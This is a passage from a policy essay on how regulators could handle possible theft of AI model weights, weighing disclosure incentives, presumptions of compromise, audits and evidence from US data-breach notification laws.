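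Suppose six developers each suffer an unexplained login, and each has a byte count that puts an upper limit on the share of its weights that could have been taken. The limits are 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. If all six stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 50%, so the three with lower limits disclose their counts. The average for the remaining three is 80%, so the developer at 60% discloses too. The regulator would then assume 90% for the last two, so the developer at 80% also discloses. Only the developer at 100% has nothing to gain from disclosing, and the regulator can infer its limit from its silence.

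This works only if the regulator knows that every developer has a count and that nobody can fake one. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) argues that managers still withhold information that would move their share price, such as earnings forecasts, because outsiders may not know whether they have any. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that a seller with sufficiently bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news.

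Suppose there are also six developers whose counters failed, and the regulator's best guess for each of them is 50%. If the developers at 80% and 100% also stay silent, the average for the silent group is 60%. Those two now do better by hiding their figures, while the six honest developers look slightly worse than they should. The developer in the 48-hour case could be honest or hiding something. It says it lost 17 hours of logs because a disk was full, but a developer that had deleted incriminating logs could say the same.

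A presumption of compromise would treat silence as 100%, whatever the reason for it. The developer at 80% would again have a reason to show its count, but only if partial evidence got it something, such as a narrower warning. If the rebuttal were pass or fail, that developer might as well stay silent, so the agency should be able to demand the records. The rule would also burden the six developers whose counters failed, though it is aimed at the two that were hiding their counts. That is easier to defend if all of them knew about the rule in advance and could have installed a second counter.

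A developer also decides in private how hard to look for evidence. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models someone who learns in secret and has only a limited ability to misreport the findings. In equilibrium, the recipient of the report is as sceptical as possible and learns everything that person discovered, but a developer that barely searched would have discovered very little.

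### How strong the presumption should be

Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000), in *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, model a presumption as the weight a court gives to each side's evidence. The defendant first decides how much care to take, knowing that a lawsuit may follow. A strong presumption in favour of defendants prevents lawsuits altogether but leads defendants to shirk. A strong presumption in favour of plaintiffs has the opposite effects, and a moderate one leaves some shirking and some lawsuits.

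Bernardo and colleagues find that whether a strong or moderate presumption is best depends on how much the defendant's effort matters to society, how much it costs to sue, and how much more easily careful defendants can defend themselves than careless ones. They apply their model to US securities lawsuits, courts' deference to company directors, and directors' duties when a firm is close to failing.

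For weights, the developer's effort matters a great deal, and a confidential report is much cheaper than a lawsuit. Both points favour a strong presumption. It is less clear that careful developers could rebut the presumption more easily than careless ones. A careful developer might do so in an afternoon with a byte count from a switch outside its own network, which a careless developer would not have. But if an intruder erased the careful developer's records, the rule would treat both alike. The more often that happens, the less the rule encourages developers to be careful. Accepting evidence that is hard to erase is therefore as important as choosing the right burden of proof.

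### The reward for looking less

The chief objection to a trigger based on detected anomalies is that it penalises detection. Suppose a developer has two unexplained logins a year, and each one it detects costs $2 million in investigation and delay. It would pay $3.6 million a year with monitoring that catches 90% of them, but only $400,000 with monitoring that catches 10%. A developer also has its own reasons to catch thieves, but it may lose much less from a stolen model than the public would.

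*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models two identical firms whose breaches can spread to each other. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. A regulator audits firms at random and fines them for unreported breaches.

Let q be the cost of reporting a breach, S the fine and a the chance of an audit. A firm that reports pays q. A firm that stays silent pays nothing unless an audit exposes the breach, in which case it pays q + S. Its expected cost is therefore a(q + S), and reporting is at least as cheap when:

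a ≥ q/(q + S)

Without audits, firms that stay silent pay no fine, however large it is. If the fine equals the cost of reporting, the regulator must audit half of all firms to deter silence. In Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees, that would have meant 40,000 audits.

Few companies train the most capable AI models, so auditing them would be far more practical. If a law covered 20 developers, an audit rate of 50% would mean ten audits. If confidentiality cut the cost of reporting to a tenth of the fine, the regulator would need to audit only about 9% of developers. However, real audits would miss some breaches, which this model does not account for. If an audit found only half of the hidden breaches and the fine equalled the cost of reporting, the regulator would have to audit every developer.

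The audits also can't distinguish a firm that concealed a breach from one that never noticed it, so both pay the fine. This is harsh on the unaware firm, but it largely answers the objection. At the minimum audit rate, a(q + S) equals q, so an unaware firm expects to pay as much as one that detects and reports its breach. Firms can no longer avoid the consequences of a breach by monitoring less, although they still save the cost of monitoring, which the model leaves out. If the regulator excused ignorance, monitoring less would again let firms avoid those consequences.

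A regulator could also raise the fine and audit less often. The average cost to an unaware firm would stay the same, but a few unlucky firms would pay all the fines. Laube and Böhme conclude that mandatory reporting is socially worthwhile mainly when breaches spread easily, reporting is cheap, firms detect most breaches, and the authority turns reports into useful advice. They found no empirical evidence that authorities are good at producing such advice.

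A reporting duty could also push spending the other way. In a companion model, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) find that firms spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some ways of enforcing the duty may shift their priorities from detection to prevention. A developer that recorded the theft of its weights would have strong evidence to rebut a presumption based on missing logs, but it would not have prevented the theft.

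### Logging duties, audits and credit for prompt reports

A law could require developers to log every attempt to read their weights and every byte that leaves the servers holding them. Failing to keep these logs would then break the law, whereas US court rules on lost electronic records don't cover logs that nobody created. But a list of required logs would go out of date as intruders found new routes. The requirement also wouldn't make anyone read the logs, so the law would need HIPAA's reasonable-diligence rule as well.

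Audits can test whether monitoring works. For example, an inspector could use an unfamiliar account to open a dummy weight file and see how long the developer takes to notice. But an auditor who arrives months after a real intrusion may find that the logs have expired, and an auditor paid by the developer may not want to find problems. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 do not cover incident reporting.

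If the law treated developers more lightly for reporting promptly, they would lose less by reporting. For instance, a developer that reported within 72 hours and had kept the required logs might face no fine for the weakness that let the intruder in. This would do nothing about intrusions the developer never noticed, and it would give a late developer another reason to misdate its discovery. A careless developer could also use a quick report to escape blame for a weakness it had ignored for a year. The law should therefore withhold the benefit from developers that knew about the weakness and left it open.

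### Whether breach laws have reduced harm

The closest real-world evidence comes from US state laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data has been stolen. All 50 states adopted such a law between 2003 and 2018, but at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. In a working version of the paper, Romanosky and colleagues estimated a 5.7% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. They used 800 half-yearly observations and controlled for lasting differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

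The researchers found no extra benefit from stricter laws, including those that required notice whenever someone acquired the data, whether or not harm was likely. One reason may be that few people act on a notice. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people eligible for free credit monitoring took it. Similarly, a warning about stolen weights would help only if the government that received it acted on it.

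In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) studied particular provisions by comparing each state that adopted one with a weighted mix of states that had not.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify people | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Fixed time limit for notice | −9.3% |
| Notice if a thief takes encrypted data with its key | −11.5% |
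| Right for consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches the company judges low-risk | +4.9% |

The result for regulators is encouraging for confidential reports to an agency, and the result for encryption keys supports copying the clause on keys from the FTC's Safeguards Rule. The figure for time limits is less reliable, because the comparison states matched least well overall there. The increase in the last row is odd, because an extra letter can hardly cause a theft. More letters might have led more people to report thefts, but Kesari saw little evidence of this. Or people who received many trivial letters may have ignored the important ones.

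Studies disagree about whether policy can reduce data breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches and no long-term fall in the misuse of stolen data. It described these as precise estimates of no effect, which held across types of firm, breach and law. By contrast, *Fool Me Twice?* (2019), which used data on breaches from 2005 to 2016, found that policies that make a breach more expensive cut a firm's later breaches by up to 50%.

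Part of the conflict may come from counting breaches. As Romanosky and colleagues pointed out, a disclosure law makes more breaches public, so the count can rise even if companies become more secure. That does not explain why one study found a drop in identity theft and another found no drop in data misuse. The earlier study also used a method that, according to Kesari, can give biased results when states adopt laws at different times. On balance, the laws probably had little or no effect.

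A presumption for weights could work better or worse than consumer breach notices. It could work worse because nobody can block the use of a stolen model the way consumers can freeze their credit. It could work better because a few governments and large companies are more likely to act on a warning than millions of people who get a form letter. Legislators should not judge the rule by whether reported compromises fall, since an effective rule would probably increase them at first.

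### Markets, attackers and small developers

Breach laws are supposed to make companies careful partly because customers will desert a company that loses their data. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this on Home Depot, a US hardware chain from which thieves stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with 114 stores farther away, over 20 weeks around the disclosure. If customers had left Home Depot because of the breach, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more business.

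The estimated difference in sales was zero, but the margin of error was about 18% either way, so the study could have missed a fairly large loss. The figures for store visits were more precise and ruled out a fall of more than about 5%. Customers of an AI developer might care even less, because a stolen copy of a model doesn't expose their data.

Investors react when firms announce data breaches. Laube and Böhme cite a study in which firms lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement, while Romanosky and colleagues cite one that found a brief fall of 0.6%. Companies try to limit these losses. *Firms time announcements of data breaches to bury the bad news* (2022) describes research by Schuetz and Foerderer, who found that firms announce breaches when other big stories are in the news. They estimated that this timing cuts the median loss in market value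 from $347 million to $85 million. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, found that the laws made share-price crashes more likely, apparently because managers held back bad news.

Developers have less reason to delay a report until a busy news day if the report is confidential. But if an agency formally presumed that someone had copied a listed company's best model, investors might well consider that important, and the company might have to disclose it under the SEC's rule. Legislators should decide in advance how confidential reporting fits with the duty to inform investors. Otherwise, a presumption meant only as a precaution could become public within days and unintentionally affect the company's share price.

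Reports can also help attackers. If a report describes a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed, anyone who steals the report learns how to get in, and an agency that collects such reports from every developer is an attractive target. The first report could leave out the technical details, since a government can plan for a stolen model without knowing which flaw the thief used. The developer can supply those details after fixing the flaw.

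An agency that received too many trivial reports might miss a serious one. The narrow trigger should limit the number of reports, but a developer that gets credit for reporting quickly may report everything to be safe. The agency could respond by publishing anonymised examples of logins that did not need a report.

Small developers would find the rule hardest to afford. A $500,000 outside investigation would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $10 million 5%. Exempting small companies would be a mistake if their models are powerful, because a powerful model is worth stealing whoever trained it. It would be better for the agency to pay for the investigator, and to accept the cloud host's byte counts so that a small developer doesn't have to build its own system for counting them.

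### Two simpler rules

Instead of creating presumptions, legislators could require developers to report the anomaly itself, as the FRONTIER Act would for unauthorised access to weights, or require an independent investigation after every confirmed intrusion.

| | Report the anomaly | Independent investigation | Presumption of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency learns | That someone got in | What the surviving records show | Nothing new, but it knows what to assume |
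| Main cost | Staff time spent on harmless cases | Scarce and expensive experts | Precautions against thefts that mostly did not happen |
| Incentive to look less | Weak, if reports are confidential and have no further consequences | Strong, if the developer pays | Strong, without audits and logging duties |
| Result in the 48-hour case | A report within days | A better search that may still leave a gap | Plans for a stolen model |

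A rule requiring developers to report the anomaly would be the easiest to obey, because they would have to describe only what they saw. The agency would hear about the 48-hour login while the cloud host still had its records. But if nothing further happened, the agency would have a report about an unknown account and no reason to warn anyone.

An independent investigator might find evidence that the developer missed or preferred not to look for, such as a reading from a switch outside its network. That evidence could establish whether a compromise occurred, which a presumption cannot do. But good investigators are scarce, and if one were sent to every intrusion, they would spend much of their time on minor ones, such as break-ins to forgotten test accounts.

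The three rules work best in sequence. The developer reports the anomalous access, an investigator comes in if the developer's records can't settle the matter, and the presumption applies if the investigator can't settle it either. If legislators will pass only one rule, it should be the duty to report, because an agency can't apply the other two to access it doesn't know about.
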